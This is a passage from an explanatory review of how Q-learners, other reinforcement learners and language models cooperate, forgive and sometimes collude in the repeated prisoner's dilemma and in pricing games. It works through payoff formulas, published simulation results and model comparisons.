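With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection's advantage is 2 − q. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, it grows from 1.5 with κ = 1 to 1.75 with κ = 2, and approaches 2 as κ rises. An agent that remembers only its best results compares 5 with 3 and defects. With other payoffs, leniency can reduce the advantage. If mutual cooperation were worth 4.5 instead of 3, the advantage against the same partner would fall from 0.75 with κ = 1 to 0.625 with κ = 2, but it would never fall below 0.5.

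Other optimistic rules also rank defecting above cooperating, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. With a random partner and β/α = 0.1, a hysteretic agent's values settle at 4.64 for defecting and 2.73 for cooperating. In the lenient replicator equation, the probability of cooperating falls from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof assumes that the agent faces the same mix of partner choices whichever action it takes. This assumption fails if the partner reacts to earlier rounds, or if the partner's behavior changed between the periods in which the agent formed its two value estimates.

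### Remembering the last round

An agent that remembers one round can learn a separate choice for each of that round's four possible outcomes. Defecting now may then reduce its later rewards if its partner responds. The discount factor γ determines how much that later loss counts, and can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another round.

The table shows what five simple strategies do after each outcome. C means cooperate and D means defect.

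| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | D | C | D |
| **Grim trigger** | C | D | D | D |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | C | D | D | C |
| **Lose-shift** | D | D | D | C |

An agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift repeats its action after the two higher rewards, T and R, and changes it after the two lower ones. Two such agents return to cooperation two rounds after one of them defects by mistake, whereas two grim-trigger agents never do.

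Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose each agent must choose at the start between grim trigger and always defecting, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.6. The total discounted rewards are then:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | grim trigger | always defect |
|---|---:|---:|
| **grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **always defect** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

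Either strategy is an equilibrium when both agents choose it, and grim trigger is the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to pick it. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold to measure how risky cooperation is. For an agent that keeps the higher of two totals, the threshold drops to 29%. Leniency could therefore help agents that judge whole strategies by their total rewards. Q-learning agents don't do this, because they update the value of a single action after every round.

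### How starting values can lead to cooperation

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that ordinary Q-learners with one round of memory can go from always defecting to playing win-stay, lose-shift. They do so because their starting values are optimistic, not because their update rule is.

Win-stay, lose-shift must first be an equilibrium. An agent that defects once against a partner using it gets T and then P before cooperation resumes, instead of R twice. Defecting doesn't pay if T + γP is less than R + γR, or

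γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is 1, so no discount factor is high enough. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4 instead of 3, γ only has to exceed ⅓.

The theorem also sets limits on the starting values. Write Q(DD, C) for the value of cooperating after both agents defected, and so on. Both agents begin by defecting in every situation, so defecting must start with the higher value everywhere. The other conditions are

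P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C). The outer limits are the values of permanent mutual defection and permanent mutual cooperation. The middle one is the value of alternating between the two, starting with defection. The starting values for cooperating are therefore optimistic only by comparison with mutual defection, and they stay below what lasting cooperation would bring.

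With R = 4, P = 1 and γ = 0.5, the three limits are 2, 4 and 8. These starting values satisfy all the conditions:

| After the last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Both defected** | 3 | 5 |
| **Both cooperated** | 6 | 7 |

Without exploration, learning goes through three phases:

1. Both agents defect and receive 1 each round. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards 2. When it drops below 3, both agents cooperate.
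2. The agents now play lose-shift, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards 4. When it drops below 6, both agents continue to cooperate.
3. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 6 towards 8, so the agents have no reason to change again. They still defect after a mismatch, because they have never updated those values, and the result is win-stay, lose-shift.

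Low rewards drive the first two phases, so optimistic updating would slow or prevent them. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first phase takes 22 rounds. A hysteretic agent that lowers its values at a rate of 0.01 would need 220 rounds, and a Distributed Q-learning agent, which never lowers a value, would defect forever. A lenient agent would mostly have to wait for its leniency to fade.

The theorem guarantees that agents that explore will reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough. The proof bounds how often the agents are likely to explore and how far each exploratory move can shift a value, to show that a few such moves can't change which action the agents prefer. But the theorem's definition of a cooperative policy includes lose-shift, and two agents that play lose-shift cooperate in only half of the rounds.

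Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of settings, with γ = 0.6. Cooperation was more common with smaller learning and exploration rates, and it never arose when the exploration rate was 20%. The agents kept defecting when the starting values met none of the conditions, and switched back and forth between lose-shift and always defecting when the values met only the first.

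The starting values of a neural network can't easily be set by hand, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained a network against a random partner. This taught it to defect but also left its values high. With the payoffs in the example, plus T = 5 and S = 0, defecting against a random partner is worth 6, three times the value of permanent mutual defection. When the network then played against itself with falling exploration, it reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps.

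### One table for two agents

The proof depends heavily on strict self-play, in which both agents use the same table of values. Without exploration, they always choose the same action, so neither ever receives T or S. The limits on the starting values don't include T or S either. In effect, a single learner chooses between shared rewards of R and P, and the temptation to defect against a cooperator doesn't affect the result.

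Separate tables could disrupt the first phase. If agent 1's value for defecting drops below 3 a few rounds before agent 2's does, agent 1 cooperates alone and gets 0. Agent 2 gets 5 for defecting, which raises its value for defecting just as agent 2 was about to switch to cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a proof for separate tables to future work. They cite other researchers' simulations, in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time but kept switching strategies.

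Agents also learn different strategies when their partners change during training. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched Q-learners within larger groups, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Agents with one fixed partner had hardly ever learned it.

### A lasting bias towards cooperating

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied a bias that, unlike starting values, never fades. His agents remember no earlier rounds and update their values in the ordinary way, but they choose the action with the highest

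Q(a) + b · G(a)

where G(a) is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and b is the size of the bias. A positive b makes the agent cooperate even when its value for defecting is slightly higher.

The bias helps with what Compte calls a Q-trap. When both agents defect, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets S, so its estimate of the value of cooperating falls. The agents can discover that mutual cooperation is better only if both try it in the same round. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds and then picks either action at random, they both try it once in 400 rounds on average, and one success may not be enough to change their preferences. Agents without a bias alternate between long periods of defection and better periods, in which cooperation repeatedly breaks down and restarts. A bias towards cooperating makes the long periods of defection rarer and shorter.

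Biased agents sometimes cooperate when defecting would bring a higher immediate reward, so a self-interested designer might not want one. Compte assumes that each designer picks the bias that earns its own agent the most, for example by testing different versions, and looks for pairs of biases that neither designer would change. He found such pairs that produced more cooperation than ordinary Q-learning. The bias can't be too strong, because an ordinary learner facing a partner that always cooperates will eventually learn that defecting earns more. In principle, a designer might also gain from a bias towards defection.

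Biased agents compare even better with ordinary learners when rewards are noisy. If each agent's rewards vary independently, ordinary learners find it harder to return to cooperation at the same time, but biased agents cooperated about as much as they did without noise. In the 2025 version of the paper, *Learned Collusion*, Compte finds that stable biases sustain cooperation whatever the starting conditions.

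These pairs of biases are stable only against other biases. Compte doesn't test whether an agent with a different kind of strategy, such as one that remembers earlier rounds, could exploit them. He also uses "lenient" for strategies that check more often whether cooperation is worthwhile again, which is closer to forgiveness than to ignoring low rewards in an update.

### Cooperation that eventually collapses

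Ordinary agents without memory can also appear to have learned to cooperate. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, simulated two such agents with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.8 and a constant temperature of 1. In one run, the agents' initial probabilities of cooperating were 90% and 70%, and they soon cooperated almost all the time. Cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds, and the agents eventually entered a cycle that never settled.

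Mutual cooperation lasted because the agents almost never tried defecting. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and an agent whose value for defecting is still 2 defects only about once in 440,000 rounds. Defecting against a cooperator brings 5 now and, by the agent's estimate, 0.8 × 15 = 12 later, for a total of 17. But each defection moves the agent's value for defecting only a hundredth of the way toward 17, so the first raises it by 0.15. The next defection then comes slightly sooner, and after enough of them the agent defects regularly.

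This is the exception that the leniency proof allowed for. The value of cooperating is current, but the value of defecting is out of date. As in the stag hunt, the replicator equation for Q-learning does not capture this because it assumes that both values are updated equally often. For the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that agents will settle within a few hundred rounds and cooperate about 23% of the time.

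Goll and colleagues replaced that equation with one that accounts for how often each action is updated. The new equation reproduces the long period of cooperation and shows that this period isn't an equilibrium. It also explains the cycling. When one agent starts to cooperate more, its partner's value for defecting rises quickly, because the partner defects often and so updates that value often. The partner then stops cooperating, the first agent's rewards fall, and the roles reverse. At a temperature of 1, the cycling appears when the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. With a discount factor of 0, the simulated agents settled near the predicted 23%.

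High starting values had the opposite effect here from the one in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. When all values started around 25, the maximum possible return, the long periods of cooperation didn't occur. The agents kept trying both actions while their values came down, which kept both estimates up to date. Cooperation lasted longest when values started near 0 and the agents already leaned towards cooperating.

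Two other analyses support the view that agents without memory cooperate because of how they learn. Xu and Zhao, in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, show that in a broad class of symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma, only strict Nash equilibria survive in the long run. They attribute cooperation in simulations to insufficient learning. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derives a formula that uses the payoffs and the learning rate to predict whether agents will be cooperating or defecting when they stop exploring. Agents that are still cooperating at that point continue to do so, because without exploration they have no way to correct their behavior.

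### How Q-learners compare with people

Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, each player received 25 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator received 50 and the cooperator received 12. The versions combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners, stopping when neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The human results came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

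The table shows how much more people cooperated than Q-learners with one round of memory did, in percentage points. In the "more exploration" columns, the Q-learners tried each action at random about 50 times as often in each situation.

| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 | R = 32, more exploration | R = 40, more exploration | R = 48, more exploration |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
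| 0.50 | 8 | 21 | 42 | 8 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 59 | 37 | 19 | 60 | 41 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 41 | 23 | 36 | 60 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 27 | 28 | 44 | −2 | −4 |

With the standard amount of exploration, people cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest with a discount factor of 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and Q-learners less than 1%. More exploration made Q-learners cooperate slightly more than people in the two versions with the highest discount factor and R of at least 40, but it reduced their cooperation in several others.

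The condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium helps to explain this pattern. The discount factor must exceed 0.09 with R = 48 and 0.67 with R = 40. With R = 32 it would have to exceed 2.6, which is impossible. An agent that defects once in that version gains 18 and loses only 7 in the next round, although Kasberger and colleagues still describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium there. With R = 32, a discount factor of 0.95 and more exploration, 92% of Q-learners always defected. Meeting the condition isn't sufficient for cooperation, however, since Q-learners also failed to cooperate with R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75.

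Q-learners also used different strategies from people to cooperate. When R was at least 40 and the discount factor at least 0.9, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. In the same games, Q-learners mostly learned one of three strategies: tit-for-tat; win-stay, lose-shift; or lose-shift, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Lose-shift was the most common strategy with R = 48 and a discount factor of at least 0.9, although a partner can easily exploit it by defecting whenever it cooperates. More exploration made win-stay, lose-shift the most common cooperative strategy.

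The starting values in these experiments were not optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95, they were between 120 and 121, while permanent mutual defection is worth 500. Five other ways of setting them, some optimistic, led to broadly the same strategies. Early exploration may explain this. Against a partner that still chooses at random, defecting earns an average of 37.5 per round, or a discounted total of 750, so agents can acquire high values before their partners settle. Xu and Zhao likewise find that heavy early exploration inflates values. Training against a random partner, as Bertrand and colleagues did with their network, has a similar effect.

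Q-learners may still help predict when people will cooperate, even if they cooperate less than people do. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) found that simulations of Q-learning pairs helped to predict this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Kasberger and colleagues' results, too, both people and Q-learners generally cooperated more when mutual cooperation had a higher payoff and the game was likely to last longer.

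### When cooperation harms others

Economists study the same behaviour as a possible danger to consumers. For two competing sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other. Both sellers earn more if they cooperate, but their customers pay more. When programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level, economists call it algorithmic collusion.

Bertrand and colleagues report that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were using pricing software by 2015. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where learning algorithms spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the algorithms, as one would expect if the programs were learning not to undercut each other.

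In pricing simulations that Kasberger and colleagues review, Q-learning sellers often kept prices high. When one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, so the seller that undercut gained briefly and then lost. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, derive conditions on the values at the end of experimentation under which such sellers learn to charge more than the competitive price. Grim trigger can support these prices as an equilibrium, but charging the high price unconditionally usually can't, because the other seller could profit by undercutting. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* proves convergence for Q-learning in general repeated games with limited memory and finds a wide range of possible outcomes, many of them collusive.

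Customers pay the same high price whether the sellers have learned to punish undercutting or have not yet discovered that undercutting is profitable. The temporary cooperation in Goll and colleagues' run lasted two million rounds, which would be almost four years if prices changed once a minute. The reason for the high price matters more to a competitor, which could profit from undercutting sellers that don't respond.

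Competition law usually looks for an agreement between firms, but pricing programs can keep prices high without one. Compte found the same in a pricing game, where agents with equilibrium biases charged above the competitive price most of the time. He warns that regulators may find such biases hard to detect from outside.

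## How much forgiveness is safe with a partner who may exploit it?

In a long prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent can forgive up to a third of its partner's defections without giving the partner a reason to defect. This assumes that the partner responds to incentives. If the partner always defects, the agent loses a point each time it forgives, so it also needs a limit on its losses.

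Forgiveness differs from leniency. A lenient learner ignores low rewards when it updates its values, assuming that its partner is still making mistakes and will make fewer as it learns. A forgiving agent cooperates again after a defection, assuming that the defection was an accident or that the partner will return the cooperation. An agent can have one trait without the other. A lenient learner without memory learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and an agent with a fixed forgiving strategy needs no value estimates.

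### The largest safe rate

A tit-for-tat agent copies its partner's last action. Suppose two of them are cooperating and agent 1 defects by accident. Agent 2 defects in the next round while agent 1 cooperates, and they keep swapping roles until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Over a long game all four outcomes become equally common, however rare the accidents are, so each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, instead of the 3 it would get from steady cooperation.

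Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even the slightest noise causes this sharp drop, and that some unconditional generosity can repair it without inviting exploitation. The drop also occurs when agents act as intended but sometimes misread each other. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a tournament to find strategies that cope better with noise.

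Generous tit-for-tat, which Nowak and Sigmund studied in 1992, always cooperates after its partner cooperates and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. Two such agents recover from a single accidental defection in 1/q rounds on average.

To find the largest safe q, consider what a partner could gain by defecting. Generous tit-for-tat reacts only to the partner's last action, so in a long game the partner can do no better than the best of three plans: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate. With T, R, P and S as before, always cooperating earns R. The other two plans earn no more than that under these conditions:

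- Always defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P per round, which is at most R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).
- Alternating earns T in one round and qR + (1 − q)S in the next. The average is at most R if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The largest safe rate is therefore

q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are ⅓ and ½, so the agent can safely forgive at most ⅓ of defections. A single defection gains the partner 2 points, and retaliation in the next round loses it 3, so the agent must retaliate at least two times out of three to prevent a net gain.

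The table shows average payoffs per round. The second column assumes that 1% of actions misfire, and the others ignore accidents.

| q | Two generous agents | Partner that alternates | Partner that always defects | Agent facing that defector |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
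| 1 | 2.99 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from raising q to 10%. Raising it further to ⅓ adds only 0.06 when two generous agents play each other, and at ⅓ a partner loses nothing by alternating. An agent that is unsure of the payoffs or of its partner so has good reason to keep q well below ⅓.

The formula holds when the game is very long, accidents are rare, and later rewards count as much as early ones. With a discount factor γ, retaliation counts for less because it comes a round later, and the first limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/[γ(R − S)]. With the same payoffs, this is 26% when γ is 0.9, and no forgiveness is safe once γ falls to ⅔. Mutual cooperation must also give a higher reward than taking turns defecting, so 2R has to exceed T + S. The agent must also know what its partner did, which an independent learner can work out from its own reward if the four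 payoffs are all different and free of noise.

Forgiving strategies may also need help to become established. Discover magazine's account of Nowak and Sigmund's work describes how generous cooperators depend on harsher strategies, which clear the way for them and then die out.

### Partners that never stop defecting

Win-stay, lose-shift gives a constant defector a higher payoff than generous tit-for-tat does at its safe limit. The agent cooperates, gets 0 and switches to defecting. It then gets 1, which also counts as a loss, so it goes back to cooperating. The agent averages 0.5, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation. *The Pavlov Strategy* (Pavlov is another name for win-stay, lose-shift) cites a 1996 experiment in which 70% of people played in a similar way. Unlike the strategy, they eventually recognized constant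 defectors and stopped cooperating with them.

Learners are vulnerable in another way, because their value for cooperating can outlast the partner's cooperation. Suppose an agent without memory has settled into mutual cooperation. It values cooperating at 3 and defecting, which it has not tried for a long time, at 1. The partner then starts to defect in every round. If the agent doesn't explore, it keeps cooperating until its value for cooperating falls below 1:

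| Learner | Rounds of cooperating with the defector |
|---|---:|
| **Ordinary Q-learning, α = 0.1** | 11 |
| **LMRL2, leniency used up** | 11 |
| **Hysteretic, β = 0.01** | 110 |
| **LMRL2, θ = 1, at its starting temperature** | about 270 |
| **LMRL2, θ = 10⁷, at its starting temperature** | about 3,400 |
| **Distributed Q-learning** | no limit |

A partner can do better still by cooperating now and then. An ordinary learner keeps cooperating even if its partner defects in up to two-thirds of rounds. At that limit it earns 1 per round, no less than it would get from mutual defection. A hysteretic learner with β/α = 0.1 tolerates defection in up to 95% of rounds, and at that limit it earns about 0.14 per round while its partner earns about 4.9. Once a lenient learner's leniency has run out, it tolerates no more defection than an ordinary learner. Exploration would shorten the exploitation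 in all these cases, because defecting always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma.

Fading leniency therefore limits the damage, but the limit depends on how often the agent has used an action, regardless of how the partner has behaved. An agent could instead track how much it has lost by trusting its partner.

### M-Qubed

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, designed an algorithm, M-Qubed, that does this. M-Qubed observes its partner's actions, so it is not an independent learner, and it has access to its own payoffs but not its partner's. Crandall and Goodrich scale all payoffs to between 0 and 1, so the prisoner's dilemma payoffs become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

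The algorithm relies on the maximin value v, the highest average payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma v is 0.2, which an agent secures by always defecting. In rock, paper, scissors it is 0.5, which requires choosing at random. The main steps are:

1. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a after each possible joint action s in the previous round. Every value starts at 1/(1 − γ), as if the agent could earn the highest payoff forever. With γ = 0.95, this is 20.
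2. After each round, it sets Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Σ_b π(s′, b) Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)], where s′ is the joint action just played and π(s′, b) is the probability that the agent will now choose b.
3. It takes the action with the highest value, provided that this value exceeds v/(1 − γ). Otherwise it plays its maximin strategy.
4. It tracks its accumulated loss, L = max{0, t(v − r̄)}, where r̄ is its average payoff over t rounds. If L ever reaches a preset tolerance, it plays the maximin strategy from then on.

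As the loss approaches the tolerance, the agent gradually gives more weight to the cautious rule in step 4. It also explores at random, but only when it has not recently been in one of its highest-valued situations.

M-Qubed is optimistic only in its starting values, since step 2 treats good and bad surprises alike. The values fall as the agent learns what it can't get. In the prisoner's dilemma, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 0.6/0.05, or 12, and lasting mutual defection is worth 4. Two agents that start by defecting therefore get less than they expect while their values are above 4, and may find mutual cooperation before the values fall that far.

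The agent is guaranteed a long-run average payoff of at least v, whatever the partner does, because its total loss relative to v per round is bounded. Either the loss stays below the tolerance, or it reaches the tolerance and the agent plays its maximin strategy from then on, which stops the expected loss from growing. In both cases, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

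How much this protects an agent depends on the length of the game. With the published settings, the tolerance in a two-action game is between 200 and 400. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 0.2 per round compared with v, so it could keep cooperating for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds before reaching the limit. Over the 300,000 rounds of Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, that lowers the average by little more than 0.001, but in a game of 1,000 rounds the guarantee gives almost no protection. Once M-Qubed reaches the limit in the prisoner's dilemma, it defects forever, even if the partner starts cooperating.

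Crandall and Goodrich tested the guarantee in rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that had access to M-Qubed's current strategy. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, then recovered to an average payoff of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. A version without the maximin strategy lost for the whole game.

In self-play, M-Qubed came close to the Nash bargaining solution in nine of ten games. This standard definition of a fair compromise maximizes the product of what both players gain over their maximin values. In the prisoner's dilemma, the solution is mutual cooperation. The exception was a game that requires taking turns, which M-Qubed solved once it could remember more than one round. Of the five altered versions of M-Qubed that Crandall and Goodrich tested, the one with random instead of high starting values did worst.

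M-Qubed then competed in tournaments with 16 other algorithms. In the round-robin, every algorithm played every other and itself in twelve games, and M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, ahead of an ordinary reinforcement learner with 0.600. It also had the highest average in the prisoner's dilemma, but this was only 0.301, a quarter of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation, so most of its pairings can't have cooperated much. M-Qubed did badly in coordination games where an agent gains by insisting on its preferred outcome, and finished tenth in the battle of the sexes.

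In the evolutionary version, successful algorithms gained a growing share of the population over 1,000 generations. M-Qubed had the largest final share, averaging 34.2% across the twelve games. But in random games of pure conflict, its share eventually fell to almost zero because it lost a little to some of the surviving algorithms before its caution took effect. Removing the maximin strategy halved its average share in those games. Removing the high starting values eliminated nearly all of its share in games that reward cooperation. Against ordinary learners, optimism contributed more to M-Qubed's success than caution did, and caution mattered most against an opponent that could predict M-Qubed.

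### Aspirations that fall

One rival did better than M-Qubed in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, taking 98.6% of the population. This was the satisficing learner that Stimpson and Goodrich introduced in 2003. It keeps no values for its actions, only an aspiration level A. If its reward r is at least A, it repeats its action, and otherwise it picks one at random. It then sets

A ← λA + (1 − λ)r

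With the λ of 0.99 that Crandall and Goodrich used, the aspiration moves a hundredth of the way towards each new reward.

Suppose two such agents start with an aspiration of 1 in the scaled prisoner's dilemma. While their aspirations are above 0.6, an agent is satisfied only when it defects against a cooperator, and the cooperator soon changes its action. The agents receive an average payoff of about 0.4 while searching, so their aspirations drop below 0.6 after roughly 110 rounds. Mutual cooperation then satisfies both, and they stay with it once they both happen to cooperate in the same round. Mutual defection would satisfy them only if their aspirations fell to 0.2.

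Against a constant defector, the same agent keeps choosing at random until its aspiration falls to 0.2, which takes about 220 rounds, and then defects permanently. It loses about 22 in total compared with always defecting, far below M-Qubed's tolerance. Starting with high expectations that fade thus produces cooperation between satisficing agents and stops a crude exploiter fairly quickly.

Satisficing learning doesn't protect the agent in general. Crandall and Goodrich classify it as lacking the security guarantee, and it came second to last in random games of pure conflict. It can't learn a best reply, and an opponent can easily predict that it will repeat an action that has just satisfied it.

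### How readily language models forgive

Language models now play the same games. In the studies below, a model reads the rules and some of the history and then picks an action, without updating value estimates as rewards arrive. The results therefore concern forgiveness, not leniency in the technical sense.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 10 points and two cooperators get 8 each, so GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving immediately. When they told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)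 reports that two other models of that period, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were especially forgiving towards partners that rarely defected.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. After cooperating with a defector, four of the five models always defected. Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times out of 50, or 26%, which is just within the safe limit of ⅓. But most models were more willing to cooperate after mutual defection, and a constant defector can exploit that too. The last column is calculated from these answers, for a long game:

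| Model | Cooperates after the partner alone defected | Cooperates after both defected | Average payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 26% | 56% | 2.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0% | 42% | 2.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Claude's answers let the defector earn as much as a cooperator would, just as the win-stay, lose-shift strategy does. One added sentence could change the models' answers completely. All five models switched to defection when told to exploit the other agent, and four of them always cooperated when told to be a saint.

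Models that see a longer history and know when the game ends have mostly forgiven less. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games. After a partner defected, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%. Llama 3.3 cooperated 22.2% of the time after a defection but only 14.3% after its partner cooperated, so its higher figure is little evidence of forgiveness. Models in *CoopEval* (2026) likewise defected 80% to 100% of the time after their partner defected in the previous round.

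The number of past rounds an agent sees can also affect cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds when it saw the last two and in 20.6% when it saw the last 80. Replacing the history with an equally long one of invented cooperative rounds restored much of the cooperation, so the record of past defections reduced cooperation more than the length of the text did.

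*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports a related problem in a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. When the model played against tit-for-tat, mutual defections accumulated in the ten rounds visible to it, and it increasingly identified its partner as a constant defector and kept defecting. After ten mutual defections, tit-for-tat and a constant defector look identical, and the model can tell them apart only by cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating twice as a test loses 2 points against a constant defector. Against tit-for-tat, it gains 37 points if 20 rounds remain and both then cooperate. The test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is more than about 5%.

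Agents that can talk have another way to judge a defection. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired newer models with copies of themselves and told each pair that one agent had just defected while the other cooperated. Both could apologize before choosing again, and in a second experiment the apologizer could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The table shows how often each agent cooperated next.

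| Model | Offender, after apologizing | Wronged agent, after the apology | Offender, after compensating | Wronged agent, after compensation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% | 36% | 43% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% | 60% | 3% |

These rates of forgiveness are mostly far higher than those in Affonso's games, although the models, payoffs and instructions differ. The models chose whether to apologize or compensate, so the figures don't show that either caused the cooperation. The compensation figures also come from only 8 to 30 trials per model.

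Whether such forgiveness is safe depends on the payoffs. Ufeoshi and colleagues used three sets of payoffs, for which the formula for generous tit-for-tat limits the rate of forgiveness to 67%, 75% and 0%. An apology without compensation doesn't raise these limits, because a partner can defect and apologize every time. Compensation can raise them if it at least cancels the offender's gain from defecting, which was 2 points in the first two sets and 5 in the third. The average transfers after a lone defection ranged from 3.5 to 5 points, enough to cancel the gain in the first two sets but, for most models, not in the third.
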